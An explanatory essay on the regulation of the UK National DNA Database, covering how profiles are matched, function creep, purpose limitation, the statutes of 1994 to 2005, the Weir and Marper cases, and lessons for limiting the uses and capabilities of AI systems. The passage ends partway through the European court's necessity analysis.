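# Forensic DNA database regulation and its lessons for limiting how AI systems are used and what they can do

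## What a DNA database holds, and what function creep and purpose limitation mean

A forensic DNA database stores genetic identification codes that police use to link people to crime scenes, and crime scenes to each other. The United Kingdom opened its National DNA Database in 1995, and other European countries and the United States run their own. These databases typically began with a limited class of offenders, then expanded to include more people, keep their data longer, and allow more uses and more powerful analysis. Courts and legislatures later reversed part of that expansion and allowed the rest.

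Governments now face a related question about artificial intelligence (AI), which is how to keep a system they approved for one job from being used for others, or from gaining abilities that nobody considered when approving it. Two legal tools come up in both fields. Purpose limitation forbids an organisation to use data for purposes incompatible with the one it collected them for. Statutory authorization requires a legislature to approve a power or use by law in advance.

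### From cheek swab to string of numbers

British police may take a DNA sample from anyone they arrest for a recordable offence. Most recordable offences can carry a prison sentence, though the category also includes begging and taxi touting. An officer usually swabs the inside of the person's cheek. The cells on the swab contain the whole genome, but the laboratory measures only a tiny part of it, at fixed places called loci (singular "locus").

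At each of these loci, a short run of DNA letters repeats several times in a row, a pattern geneticists call a short tandem repeat. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one copy of each locus from each parent, so the laboratory gets two counts per locus. The current British format, DNA-17, covers 16 loci plus a sex marker. *Supplementary content*, a guide from the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board, which oversees the database, gives an example profile that begins "X,Y; 14,19; 9.3,9.3; 12,15". The pair 14,19 means 14 repeats on one copy and 19 on the other. The number 9.3 means nine full repeats plus three letters of a tenth, and it appears twice because this person inherited it from both parents.

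The database stores that string of numbers, called a DNA profile. The profile contains no name, so police rely on its link to the Police National Computer, which holds the person's name and arrest record. At the end of March 2025 the database held 7,404,888 profiles from individuals and 700,459 from crime scenes, according to the annual report of the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025). Some people are on it twice, often because they gave police different names, so the board estimates that it covers about 6.15 million individuals.

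### How a search works

Suppose a burglar cuts a hand on a window, and the laboratory can recover only four loci from the blood, each recorded as a pair of numbers. Four loci and a sex marker are the minimum for loading a crime-scene profile, though a known person's profile must be complete. The table uses invented numbers to compare the blood with three people's stored profiles at those loci.

| | Sex | Locus 1 | Locus 2 | Locus 3 | Locus 4 |
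|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on the window | X,Y | 14,19 | 9,9.3 | 12,15 | 28,30 |
| Person A | X,X | 14,16 | 6,7 | 12,13 | 29,31 |
| Person B | X,Y | 14,19 | 9,9.3 | 12,15 | 28,30 |
| Person C | X,Y | 14,17 | 6,9.3 | 15,16 | 28,32 |

Person A differs from the blood at every locus and is ruled out. Person B matches at every locus, and the police force learns of the match. Person C did not leave the blood but shares one number with it at each locus, as a parent and child do. If B had never been on the database, police could have asked for a familial search, which looks for close relatives of whoever left the stain, and would have investigated C's family. Database staff ran 39 such searches in the year to March 2025, each with the approval of the board's chair or a nominee.

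The weight of the match with B depends on how likely unrelated people are to match by chance. If one unrelated person in ten has any given pair (again an invented figure) and the loci vary independently, the chance of agreeing at all four is (1/10)^4, or one in 10,000. Among 6.15 million people, that would produce about 615 chance matches, before the sex marker rules some out. With 16 loci, the same assumptions give a chance of one in 10^16. Real frequencies differ from locus to locus, and experts who report a full match in court normally use a deliberately cautious figure of "one in a billion". Even a full match places someone's DNA at a scene without showing how it got there.

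When police arrest someone, the software also runs a speculative search, which compares the new profile with those from all the unsolved crimes on file, although nobody suspects the person of any of them. At the end of March 2025, 220,535 crime-scene profiles were unmatched. If the search finds nothing and police have no other legal ground for keeping the person's profile, they must delete it. If they do have such a ground, the software also compares the profile with every later crime stain for as long as it stays on file.

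### Keeping the sample, keeping the profile

Retention means keeping a sample or profile after the investigation has ended. Keeping a sample differs a good deal from keeping a profile, as the Human Genetics Commission, then an advisory body to the British government, explained in *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear?* (2009). A profile shows a person's sex but otherwise serves simply as a code, with no information about appearance or medical status. A laboratory can use the sample to infer things like eye colour or likely ethnic background. It may be able to infer more as geneticists learn more, so whoever keeps samples may later be able to run tests that do not exist yet.

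Profiles can still cause harm, because comparing two of them can expose a family relationship, including one the family did not know about. But a profile reveals so much less than a sample that British law now treats profiles and samples separately. Police must destroy a sample within six months unless it is still needed as evidence, while many profiles stay in the database for life.

The commission insisted that retaining even the profile needs its own justification. While an investigation is open, police have an obvious reason to compare a suspect's DNA with the stain. After it closes, the case for keeping the profile rests on a prediction that some of the people whom police have suspected or convicted before will turn out to have committed another crime. The commission accepted that criminological evidence supports this prediction in general. It also thought that people once under suspicion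 may have legitimate reasons for wanting the record gone, and it concluded that whether a DNA database is acceptable depends largely on retention.

### When growth counts as creep

Critics of expanding databases usually call the process function creep, the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, applied the term to forensic DNA, with the Norwegian database as their main case. They defined it as changes in, and especially additions to, the use of a technology. This definition is broad enough to cover almost any growth, good or bad.

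A narrower definition came from the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, who observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and none had examined it. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. "Proper activity" implies that somebody has decided what the system is for. "Transformative" means a change of kind, and "imperceptibly" means that people mistake it for more of the same. Adding another thousand burglars to a DNA database only makes it larger, but starting to search it for relatives is transformative because it brings in people whom police never arrested. That change is easy to miss because the stored DNA profiles stay the same.

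Koops also asked why writers call some expansions creep and others innovation. He answered that creep involves a qualitative change that causes concern partly because nobody has properly acknowledged that it needs discussion. To call an expansion creep is therefore to object to how it happened as much as to its results. Even a useful expansion can be creep if it happened without that discussion, and a bad one may not be creep if it was openly debated and voted on.

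The change can also occur in people's habits around a system, where it is harder to see. A retired senior police officer told the Human Genetics Commission that early in his career, arrest was a serious step that officers avoided if a summons would do. He wrote that officers now arrested people for everything they could, and he understood that one reason was to get their DNA, since police could take a sample after an arrest but not after a report for summons. The commission had heard similar accounts and warned that they were very difficult to verify, but it took seriously the possibility that the database was changing police practice in ways that would make it seem increasingly indispensable.

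There is a reasonable case for allowing new uses, and DNA profiling itself is an example. Its first forensic use was in an immigration dispute, where it showed that a boy of Ghanaian descent was related to his siblings in Britain. In 1986 investigators in Leicestershire used it in a new kind of case, the rape and murder of two girls. The tests showed that the same man had raped both girls, and that he was not the suspect in custody, who had confessed to one of the killings. Police released the suspect and eventually caught the real killer. Nobody had planned this use when the technique was new, but it helped an innocent man once people learned what profiling could do.

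Data scientists make the same argument about reuse in general. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) collects several versions of it, including one from two legal scholars who thought the principle of purpose limitation would have to be abandoned. Biega and Finck accept that reuse has benefits. For example, recordings from voice-operated devices can train software that predicts something about a speaker's health. But they argue that such systems also do harm, and that the law can address the harm without giving up the benefits. The voice example illustrates both the benefit and the potential for harm, because an early warning of illness is valuable to the speaker but perhaps also to the speaker's insurer.

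In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz objects to Koops on other grounds. He argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be adaptable, so new functions are normal, and calling them "creep" makes them sound accidental. He adds that whoever has the power to define a system's purpose also decides what counts as a departure from it. Both points are fair, but somebody still has to decide openly whether a particular new function is acceptable. According to Kornweitz, Koops asks for much the same thing, with regular assessment of what a system does and an argument for any change from those who want to keep it.

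### Four directions of growth

"Expansion" can mean several things, and a limit on one may not restrict the others. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the Swedish legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi distinguishes three in the history of his country's surveillance law: how detailed a picture surveillance gives of a person, how many people it can reach, and how far legislators later weaken the safeguards. He adds that changes in technology can alter all three. For DNA databases, it is more useful to divide expansion slightly differently, into more people, longer retention, more uses and more capability.

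Adding more people to a DNA database and retaining profiles for longer are easy to confuse because both make the database bigger. In the year to March 2025, laboratories loaded 335,933 new profiles from individuals and 157,392 were removed, so the total rose by roughly 178,500. A government could have stopped that rise by sampling fewer people or by deleting profiles sooner, but the two choices would have affected different people.

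A database gains uses when stored profiles are searched in new ways, as in a familial search, and gains capability when the material itself yields more information than before. In July 2014 the British database moved from 10 loci to 16. *Data to support the implementation of National DNA Database* (2014), an official release, reported that the new test got fuller profiles from tiny or degraded stains and made chance matches rarer still, which protects innocent people as well as helping police. The oversight board has since approved the future storage of markers on the Y chromosome, which men inherit through the male line. These markers help investigators pick out a man's DNA from a sample in which a woman's predominates, a common difficulty in sexual offence cases, but they also reveal information about his male relatives. The project's managers checked the governing statute and found that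 Parliament would not need to amend it.

These four directions fall into two kinds of drift. Use drift occurs when a system's abilities stay the same but it covers more people, retains material for longer or serves new purposes. Capability drift occurs when a system or a store of material can now do something that it could not do, or that nobody knew it could do, when it was approved.

AI offers examples of both kinds of drift. Kornweitz mentions a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and that an employer then uses to record attendance. This is use drift, because the system still recognises the same people at the same gate. (He also mentions checking for face masks, but that would take new software and is closer to capability drift.) The photographs that British police take of people they arrest could be an example of capability drift. In its 2025 report, the oversight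 board described plans to load these photographs into a new collection that a national facial recognition service could search. A photograph that once helped an officer who already had a name in mind could then, without any change to the photograph itself, help to find the name.

Capability drift is harder to regulate because a rule's effect can change while its wording stays the same. Naarttijärvi found a clear case in Sweden. In the 1960s, data about telephone calls meant a list of numbers dialled from a landline. Later they also included the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone, but legislators kept reusing, almost verbatim, the assessment that such data were much less sensitive than the content of a call.

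Once police have destroyed a DNA sample, no laboratory can go back and measure new markers in it, even if the law later allows it. Few other kinds of data have this protection.

### What the two legal tools add

The Article 29 Working Party (2013), a panel of the EU's data protection authorities, described two parts of purpose limitation in European data protection law. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes (purpose specification), and it must not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes (compatible use). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation later kept both parts. A different purpose may still be compatible, so somebody has to assess each new use, and the panel wanted to leave some flexibility.

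The second part depends heavily on the first. An employer that collects gate records "to control access to the site" has to ask whether tracking attendance is compatible with that purpose, but it could skip the question if it had collected them "for company operations", which already include attendance. This is why the panel objected to vague statements of purpose in its opinion. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013) lists "marketing purposes" and "improving user experience" among those that will usually not suffice on their own.

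Under purpose limitation, the organisation that wants a new use normally makes the first judgement about whether it is compatible with the original purpose, and a regulator or court may review that judgement later. Under statutory authorization, the organisation has to wait for a legislature, which debates in public and can refuse. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes a change made without such a step. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a risk assessment tool that could recommend detaining or releasing a person. The agency removed the "release" option by changing the system's configuration, without formal rulemaking or a vote in Congress. One study estimated that releases fell by half.

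On paper, the British DNA database is limited to specific purposes. The statute permits its use for national security, terrorist investigations, the prevention and detection of crime, the investigation or prosecution of an offence, and the identification of a dead person, and the oversight board's rules add "and no other". This excludes use by insurers, employers and people in private paternity disputes.

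Purpose limitation does very little to restrain growth within policing. Sampling people on arrest instead of on conviction, keeping their profiles for life, searching for their relatives and measuring more loci all serve the prevention and detection of crime. None of these expansions involves a new purpose, so the question of compatibility never comes up. Police can reasonably answer that they do not know in advance which crime a profile will help to solve, and that a purpose limited to particular offences would make them discard evidence they later need. But a purpose broad enough to avoid that problem cannot also limit the database, so narrower conditions have to do so.

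The Human Genetics Commission counted four things that Britain's Police and Criminal Evidence Act of 1984 regulated: the nature of the sample, the seriousness of the offence, the level of suspicion, and the grounds for keeping the material. The list did not include how much information a laboratory could get from a sample. When Parliament debated the Act, the most advanced methods were fingerprints and blood typing, and the forensic use of DNA was unknown.

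## 1994 to 2008: how successive statutes enlarged the British database

The British DNA database grew out of amendments to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The most important came in 1994, 2001, 2003 and 2005. They lowered the level of suspicion police needed to take a sample and ended the duty to destroy material from people who had not been convicted.

Skinner and Wienroth (2019), in *Was this an ending?*, list these four Acts alongside official counts of stored profiles. The table below builds on theirs, adding the 1984 Act and replacing one figure. They give 1,611,445 profiles for the 1994 Act, but that count dates from 31 March 2002, and the official notes to the section of the law titled *Destruction of fingerprints and samples* (2001) show that new retention rules had applied since May 2001. A better figure for the 1994 rules is the "over 700,000" that a Home Office minister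 gave Parliament in March 2000, according to Hansard, the official record of debates.

| Act | Whom police could sample without consent | What they could keep | Profiles from individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Suspects in serious cases such as murder or rape, with a senior officer's approval | Nothing from people not convicted | No national database yet |
| 1994 | Anyone charged with or convicted of a recordable offence; other detained suspects with a senior officer's approval | Profiles of people convicted or cautioned, indefinitely | Over 700,000 (March 2000) |
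| 2001 | Largely unchanged | Samples and profiles of everyone lawfully sampled, indefinitely | 2,099,964 (March 2003) |
| 2003 | Anyone arrested for a recordable offence | As in 2001 | 3,085,766 (March 2005) |
| 2005 | Unchanged, but police could arrest for more offences | As in 2001, with a new permitted use: identifying the dead | 4,428,376 (March 2007) |

### From evidence in one case to a national index

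Under the 1984 Act a DNA sample was evidence in a particular case. Without consent, police could take only "non-intimate" samples such as hair or nail clippings. A mouth swab counted as intimate because it came from a bodily orifice.

The proposal to keep DNA profiles for later use came after critics had attacked the scientific evidence in several famous prosecutions, including those of the Birmingham Six and the Guildford Four, who went to prison for bombings they had not committed. In 1989 a committee of MPs recommended a DNA index as part of an effort to make such evidence more robust, according to the Human Genetics Commission. Four years later the Royal Commission on Criminal Justice recommended reclassifying mouth swabs as non-intimate, adding assault and burglary to the serious offences for which police could take samples, and letting police take a sample even if it would not help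 with the case in hand. The last change made a database possible because it let police collect DNA for future reference.

Parliament went further than the Royal Commission had asked. The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 extended sampling to all recordable offences, however minor. But it kept the 1984 rule that police must destroy material from people who were not convicted, and it added a ban on using information from a sample due for destruction, either as evidence against the person sampled or to investigate an offence. These rules took effect in April 1995, the month the database opened.

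Two smaller Acts followed. After the first, in 1996, police forces in the rest of the United Kingdom began submitting profiles. The second, in 1997, let police sample prisoners who had been convicted of certain serious and sexual offences before the new powers existed.

### Weir, B and the end of the duty to destroy

The 1994 rules relied on the police to delete profiles when cases collapsed, and the police often failed to do so. In August 1997 police in London charged Michael Weir with drug offences and swabbed his mouth. Prosecutors dropped the case in October. The swab appears to have gone, but the profile stayed on the database.

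The following January an intruder attacked Leonard Harris and his wife in their London flat, and Mr Harris later died of his injuries. Police found a glove with a small bloodstain on the grass outside, and in May the database matched the blood to Weir. Police arrested him and took a fresh blood sample, which also matched. Prosecutors relied only on the fresh sample at trial, and in July 1999 the jury convicted him of murder.

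But they also conceded that without the old profile nothing would have connected Weir to the attack. In *R v Michael Clive Joseph Weir* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that the 1994 prohibition covered evidence derived from the old profile and left a trial judge no discretion. The court quashed the conviction, although it called the DNA evidence compelling, and described the outcome as "the inevitable result of the balance struck by Parliament".

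On the same day, they ruled on the case of a man known as B. In January 1997 somebody had broken into the home of a 66-year-old woman, tied her up and raped her. A year later police took B's DNA over a different burglary, and it matched the samples from the rape, according to Press Gazette. But by then a court had acquitted B of that burglary, so police should not have had his profile. The judge at his rape trial excluded the DNA evidence, and B went free in June 1999.

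In Attorney General's Reference No 3 of 1999, the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, asked the higher courts whether that judge had been right. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge, but in December 2000 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overruled it. The Lords held that the law forbade police to use the profile in their investigation but still let a trial judge decide whether to admit the resulting evidence.

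This came too late for the Weir prosecution, which had filed its own appeal one day after the deadline. The Lords had no power to extend the deadline, as the Law Gazette reported in 2001. Weir was not convicted of the murder again until 2019, when a jury found him guilty of killing Mr Harris and a second pensioner, Rose Seferian. By then, Parliament had relaxed the rule against trying someone twice for the same crime, as ITV News explained in *Double jeopardy killer Michael Weir jailed for murdering two pensioners* (2019).

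Ministers were already considering a change to the retention rules a month after the Court of Appeal's rulings. In the official note to the Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001, the government wrote that the new retention power "arises from" the two cases. But a House of Lords ruling had dealt with the immediate problem before the Act passed. In one later case, police had kept a boy's DNA by mistake after arresting him for an assault, and it linked him to a rape. He pleaded guilty because of the Lords' ruling, according to a judgment on the case-law site BAILII. So such convictions were possible without Parliament abolishing the duty to destroy.

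A better argument for the Act was that if police had obeyed the 1994 rules, they would never have connected Weir or B with these crimes, and the judge would have had no evidence to admit or exclude. Leaving the rules alone would have meant relying on police mistakes to catch such people, so anyone who valued these matches had good reason to want the duty removed.

The 2001 Act let police keep samples and profiles "after they have fulfilled the purposes for which they were taken", provided they used them only to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crime. This is close to the opposite of purpose limitation, because material taken for one purpose stays available for every later investigation. The Act also let volunteers, such as people who gave DNA to rule themselves out of an inquiry, add their profiles to the database. Volunteers in England and Wales could not later withdraw their consent,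 though those in Scotland could.

Sections 82 and 83 of the Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001, which applied to England and Wales and to Northern Ireland respectively, also expressly extended the new power to samples that police should already have destroyed. Parliament had in effect ratified a police practice that breached its earlier law.

It is hard to know how many profiles this affected. In July 2000 the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that "perhaps as many as 50,000" should have come off the database, which then held 752,718, as Statewatch (2000), a civil liberties group, reported. The inspectors had assumed that 20% of the people sampled were never convicted. But their own report put the real share at 33% for all offences, and above 45% for the offences in the police guidelines on DNA sampling. Statewatch, in *UK: Police can keep DNA of innocent people indefinitely*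 (2004), redid the sum:

- 50,000 × 33/20 = 82,500
- 50,000 × 45/20 = 112,500

That would be between 11% and 15% of the database, compared with the inspectors' figure of about 7%. Statewatch called its range the true figure, which is too strong a claim, because the range was scaled up from an estimate and nobody had counted the profiles. Still, the range shows that 50,000 was probably too low on the inspectors' own evidence.

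The inspectors asked for urgent action to remove the profiles but also suggested that it might be time to revisit the law and keep everything. Parliament changed the law so that everything could be kept. The Human Genetics Commission later remarked that removing the offence in this way would have looked more perverse if the government had not already announced that it wanted a bigger database.

### An expansion with money and a target

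The prime minister, Tony Blair, made that announcement in 2000, when he said he wanted to profile "virtually the entire active criminal population". The government had launched the DNA Expansion Programme in April of that year to pay for it. Police forces had been reluctant to take samples, partly because each one cost about £40. According to NCJRS's summary of *DNA Expansion Programme 2000-2005* (2005), a Home Office report, the government and police invested more than £300 million over five years, sampled over 2.25 million people and collected more DNA from crime scenes. The programme aimed to have a profile of every active offender by March 2004, and the Home Office judged that it had met this goal a month late, with 2.5 million profiles.

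This target was odd because nobody has a list of active offenders. The police were filling the database with people they had charged or arrested, which included some who had never committed a crime and missed some active offenders who had never met a police officer. The police therefore could not tell from a large number of profiles whether they had the right ones.

Funding probably contributed as much to the database's growth as the statutes did. The database held about 737,000 profiles in 2000 and more than twice as many by March 2002. The 2001 Act explains part of the rise because it stopped deletions, but it hardly changed whom police could sample. Forces could also now afford to swab people they had been entitled to swab since 1995.

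The Criminal Justice Act 2003 then let police take DNA routinely after arrest rather than after charge. Previously, police who wanted DNA from a suspect before charging him needed a senior officer's approval, and the sample had to be relevant to the offence. Under the Act, a single officer's reasonable suspicion of a recordable offence was enough to put someone on the database permanently, even if the police released that person without charge.

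The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 indirectly made it easier for police to take DNA by making it easier to arrest people. Section 110 replaced the old power to arrest without a warrant, which was mainly for offences carrying at least five years in prison, with a general power to arrest for any offence if the officer had reason to think it necessary. The section does not mention DNA, but police had been able to take DNA on arrest since a change in the law two years earlier. The Act also allowed police to use the database to identify bodies and body parts, a new purpose that few people are likely to object to.

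Getting off the database was much harder. Chief constables could delete a profile at their discretion, but national police guidelines advised them to keep records until the person's 100th birthday and to remove them early only in "exceptional" cases. The guidelines also recommended automatically refusing every first application for removal. Police in England and Wales deleted 162 profiles under this procedure in the year to March 2008 and 283 in the next. Scotland, with about a tenth of the population, still required police to delete most profiles of people who were not convicted. It removed 19,211 and 16,562 profiles from the same database in those two years.

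By 31 March 2009 the database held 5,617,604 profiles of individuals, according to the National DNA Database's *Annual Report 2007-09*. (Skinner and Wienroth give the same number but date it to 2008.) About 13.5% were duplicates, so the profiles represented around 4.86 million people.

### What supporters said it was for

The police and the Home Office based their case for a larger database mainly on cold hits, in which a search of the database produces a suspect whom detectives did not already have. They could not know in advance whose DNA would match a later crime scene, so they wanted as many active offenders as possible on file. People who commit terrible crimes often come to police attention for minor offences. Steve Wright murdered five women in Ipswich in late 2006. Police identified him quickly because they had taken his DNA in 2003, when he stole a small sum from the hotel where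 he worked. The National DNA Database report said that he might have killed again if they had not found him.

Supporters also pointed out that DNA protects innocent people. In 1975 a man killed an eleven-year-old girl, Lesley Molseed, and left semen on her clothing. A jury convicted Stefan Kiszko, who had the mental and emotional age of a twelve-year-old and had confessed under questioning without a solicitor. He spent about sixteen years in custody before appeal judges accepted that the semen could not be his. In 2005 police arrested Ronald Castree over an unrelated rape allegation and released him without charge. His DNA profile matched the semen, and a jury convicted him of Lesley's murder in 2007.

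Being on the database can also benefit a person. The Human Genetics Commission heard from people in high-crime areas who were glad to have their profiles stored, because police could rule them out of each new local investigation without visiting them.

These are strong cases, but they do not all support the same law. A court convicted Wright of the hotel theft, so police could have kept his profile under the 1994 rules. Castree's profile matched when the laboratory loaded it into the database. That supports taking DNA on arrest and searching it once, but does not show that police needed to keep it for life. A test like the one that would have cleared Kiszko requires only the suspect's DNA and the stain, while a database helps an innocent suspect by identifying the actual offender.

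The case for the 2001 Act in particular depended on matches with people whose DNA police would previously have destroyed. BBC News reported that the government counted 7,990 such matches in roughly the first four years. That is a substantial number, although a match gives police only a lead.

### What critics said was wrong with it

Helen Wallace, director of GeneWatch UK, a group that monitors genetic technology, said in 2009 that the expansion had failed to deliver real benefits in solving crime and had damaged trust in the police. Official figures gave her some support. In the year to March 2003, police solved 21,098 crimes in which they had a DNA match. Six years later, the database was more than two and a half times as large, but they solved 17,463 such crimes. This suggests that the number of people on file was not limiting detections. The figures do not prove that the extra profiles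 were useless, since police can only match DNA they find at crime scenes, and the database's managers attributed a fall in matches in 2007/08 to fewer new crime-scene profiles.

English and Welsh police had wider sampling powers than any other force in the world, according to The Register's *Bioethics group raises DNA database concerns* (2007). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, argued in *The forensic use of bioinformation* (2007) that the state may override a person's liberty or privacy only for a legitimate end, and only with "relevant and compelling empirical evidence" that the means are proportionate. The council thought that taking DNA from everyone arrested, whatever the reason, failed this test. It also wanted England and Wales to adopt the Scottish rule, which required police to delete the profiles of unconvicted people in most cases. After failed proceedings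 for a serious sexual or violent crime, police could keep the profiles for three years, and then for two more at a time if a judge agreed.

The Human Genetics Commission was less sure that such a compromise made sense. Suppose a court acquits one person of murder and another of taxi touting. The law presumes both equally innocent, so it is hard to explain why police should keep the first person's profile for longer. The commission saw two fully consistent options, a database of convicted offenders and a database of everybody. It thought anything in between needed good evidence that some identifiable group of unconvicted people was more likely to offend, and that keeping their profiles helped. It concluded in 2009 that the government had not produced enough evidence that the database was useful and had made no proper effort to collect it.

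Critics worried most about who was on the database. The commission reported that the database held profiles of over three quarters of black men aged 18 to 35. The commission also cited an estimate that it had profiles of more than 30% of black males of all ages, against about 10% of white males. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, in *Keeping the right people on the DNA database?*, put the share of black men at about 40%. The numbers differ partly because the police recorded ethnicity by appearance, but nobody seriously disputed that the gap was large.

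The database's managers replied that any bias probably came from the criminal justice system as a whole and not from their own processes. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence. Once an arrest is enough to put someone on file for life, any unfairness in whom police arrest enters the database and stays there, even if a court later corrects the individual case. Future searches then fall more heavily on the same groups. The 1994 rules did not fully prevent this, since convictions can be biased too, but they did remove people who had been arrested for no good reason.

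### What Parliament actually voted on

Parliament authorized nearly every enlargement of the database. The main exceptions were the profiles that police kept unlawfully before 2001, which Parliament approved afterwards, and the guideline about 100th birthdays, which came from chief police officers. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that requiring statutory authorization will keep a system small, because the requirement was in place for the whole period and the government repeatedly met it.

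Parliament, however, never voted on whether to have a DNA database. It voted on amendments to a general law about police powers, each on a narrow question, such as whether police could also swab people on arrest. An MP could have supported all of them without deciding that the state should hold the profiles of nearly five million people. For that reason, the Human Genetics Commission recommended a dedicated statute to establish the database, list its permitted uses and make any other use a crime. Such a law would have forced a debate about the whole system. It is much less clear that it would have produced a smaller database, because there was little organised public opposition and both the government and the police wanted growth.

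France did begin with a law specifically about a DNA database, but the database still grew. The 1998 statute covered sexual crimes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, legislators added other serious offences such as terrorism and voluntary manslaughter. In 2003 they extended it to most offences, including simple theft and graffiti, and to suspects as well as convicted people. They set no minimum age and made it a crime to refuse a sample. The database held roughly 11,000 people in October 2003, 1.27 million profiles in December 2009 and 4.4 million at the end of 2024. By 2009 the head of one French judges' union was complaining that the country was building a universal database even though nobody defended the idea.

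France began with a narrower purpose than Britain and wrote it into law, but a later parliamentary majority could widen that purpose as easily as an earlier one had set it. In Britain, the first effective check came from outside the country, when the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the government in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* in December 2008.

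## 2001 to today: the European court cases on keeping DNA

The case that ended at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg began with two arrests in Sheffield in early 2001. In January police charged an eleven-year-old boy, called S in the court papers, with attempted robbery. In March they charged Michael Marper, a 38-year-old with no criminal record, with harassing his partner. They took fingerprints and a DNA sample from each. On 14 June a court acquitted S and prosecutors formally dropped the case against Marper, who had reconciled with his partner.

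The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 took effect on 11 May, after the arrests but a few weeks before the two cases ended. Before the Act, South Yorkshire Police would have had to destroy the material. In July the force wrote to S's solicitors that the Act was retrospective and that "all fingerprints and samples that were due for destruction will be retained". The chief constable gave the courts one example of an exception, a woman who had accepted a court order to keep the peace on condition that police destroyed her DNA.

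S and Marper asked the courts to overrule him. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. British judges apply Article 8 under the Human Rights Act 1998.

### Three defeats in Britain

They lost first in the High Court, in March 2002. Mr Justice Leveson doubted that keeping the material, as opposed to taking it, interfered with private life, and he thought that preventing crime justified keeping it even if it did. He pointed out that a search picked out a person only if their profile matched DNA from a crime scene, so the database was not a list of suspects.

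The argument changed in the Court of Appeal that September, when the civil liberties group Liberty intervened. Liberty worried less about the DNA profile, which is a string of numbers, than about the sample it came from. A sample might reveal a latent genetic illness or a person's true parentage. Scientists might also one day use it to estimate someone's propensity to commit crime, which police could plausibly describe as crime prevention. Liberty asked why police could not keep the profile and destroy the sample.

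The England and Wales Court of Appeal responded to Liberty's concerns in *Marper & Anor v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire & Anor* (2002). Lord Justice Waller listed the benefits of keeping samples, including upgrading old profiles and extracting new markers as the technology improved. Lord Woolf, the Lord Chief Justice, agreed that scientists were learning to get more and more out of a sample. But the police were not proposing to do any of the things Liberty feared, and he thought the court should "not try to anticipate events" because a court could rule on a new use if police later found one.

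Lord Justice Sedley said the main reason to keep a sample was that science might extract more information from it in future, "and this, paradoxically, is also the case against retention". He imagined a laboratory ten years later identifying a tendency to violence from someone's DNA. He too trusted later law to deal with that, since the Convention would oblige Parliament to make rules for any such use.

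Sedley agreed that the appeal should fail, although some accounts describe him as dissenting. But he wanted chief constables to destroy the DNA of anyone they were satisfied was free of suspicion. Woolf and Waller rejected this because police would then be grading innocent people by how innocent they seemed.

In July 2004 all five judges in the House of Lords dismissed the next appeal, and four of them doubted that keeping DNA interfered with private life at all. *Police to retain DNA from acquitted suspects*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted Lord Steyn's view that Liberty's fears were "not relevant in respect of contemporary use". He said that if science moved on, "judicial decisions can be made, when the need occurs". Lord Brown could think of only one logical objection to being on the database, that it made a person easier to catch if he offended later. Statewatch reported that he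 answered the fear that a future state might re-analyse the samples with a line from the Gospel of Matthew, "Sufficient unto the day is the evil thereof." Baroness Hale alone was clear that retention interfered with private life, because little could be more private than a person's genetic make-up, but she still thought it justified.

The Lords' approach is sensible in principle, because courts decide disputes about what people have done, and almost any government record might be unlawful if speculation about misuse were enough. Its weakness is that somebody has to discover the new use and challenge it in court, and by then the police already hold the samples.

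### The Article 8 test

The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), where all 17 judges of its Grand Chamber ruled for S and Marper. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights to the member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union.

Under Article 8, judges first ask whether the state has interfered with private life. The British government argued, much as it had in London, that objections to keeping samples rested on theoretical future uses. The Strasbourg judges replied that a person's concern about future use was "legitimate and relevant", because genetics and information technology were developing so quickly that the court could not rule out harms nobody could yet predict. They also relied on what a sample already contained, including information about health. They therefore found that keeping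 a sample was an interference, even if the laboratory only ever read a small part of it.

The judges reached the same result for DNA profiles without having to speculate, because British police had already used profiles to look for offenders' relatives and to infer likely ethnic origin.

The court's disagreement with the Lords over possible future uses is the one that matters most for technology, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. Future uses helped to establish that Article 8 applied to samples. That did not make keeping samples unlawful, because a state can still justify an interference. The legal blog Head of Legal, whose author favoured a large database, complained that the court had given "far too much weight" to the abstract and to science fiction. The complaint would be stronger if the result had depended on future uses, but the judges found the interference unjustified for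 reasons that concerned the existing database.

The judges next considered whether the interference was lawful, which requires a basis in national law that is clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. The 2001 Act clearly allowed police to keep DNA but was much vaguer about what they could do with it. The judges thought "prevention or detection of crime" could be read very broadly, and said the law needed detailed rules on matters such as storage, use, access by outsiders and destruction. They did not decide whether the Act failed this test and went on to necessity, which raised similar questions.

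The government easily showed a legitimate aim, preventing crime. The judges observed that the purpose had widened, since police take a suspect's DNA to link that person to a particular crime but keep it to help identify future offenders. Under the principle of purpose limitation, keeping the DNA might have counted as a new purpose that needed its own compatibility assessment. The court, applying Article 8, accepted the wider purpose as legitimate and went on to consider whether it justified the intrusion.

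The hardest step was to show that retention was "necessary in a democratic society". The state has to show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the interference proportionate to its aim. National authorities have some latitude in judging this, called the margin of appreciation. It narrows when most other countries have settled on stricter rules, as they had here. The United Kingdom was the only member state that expressly allowed police to keep the DNA of unconvicted people systematically and indefinitely, though Scotland had declined to do so.

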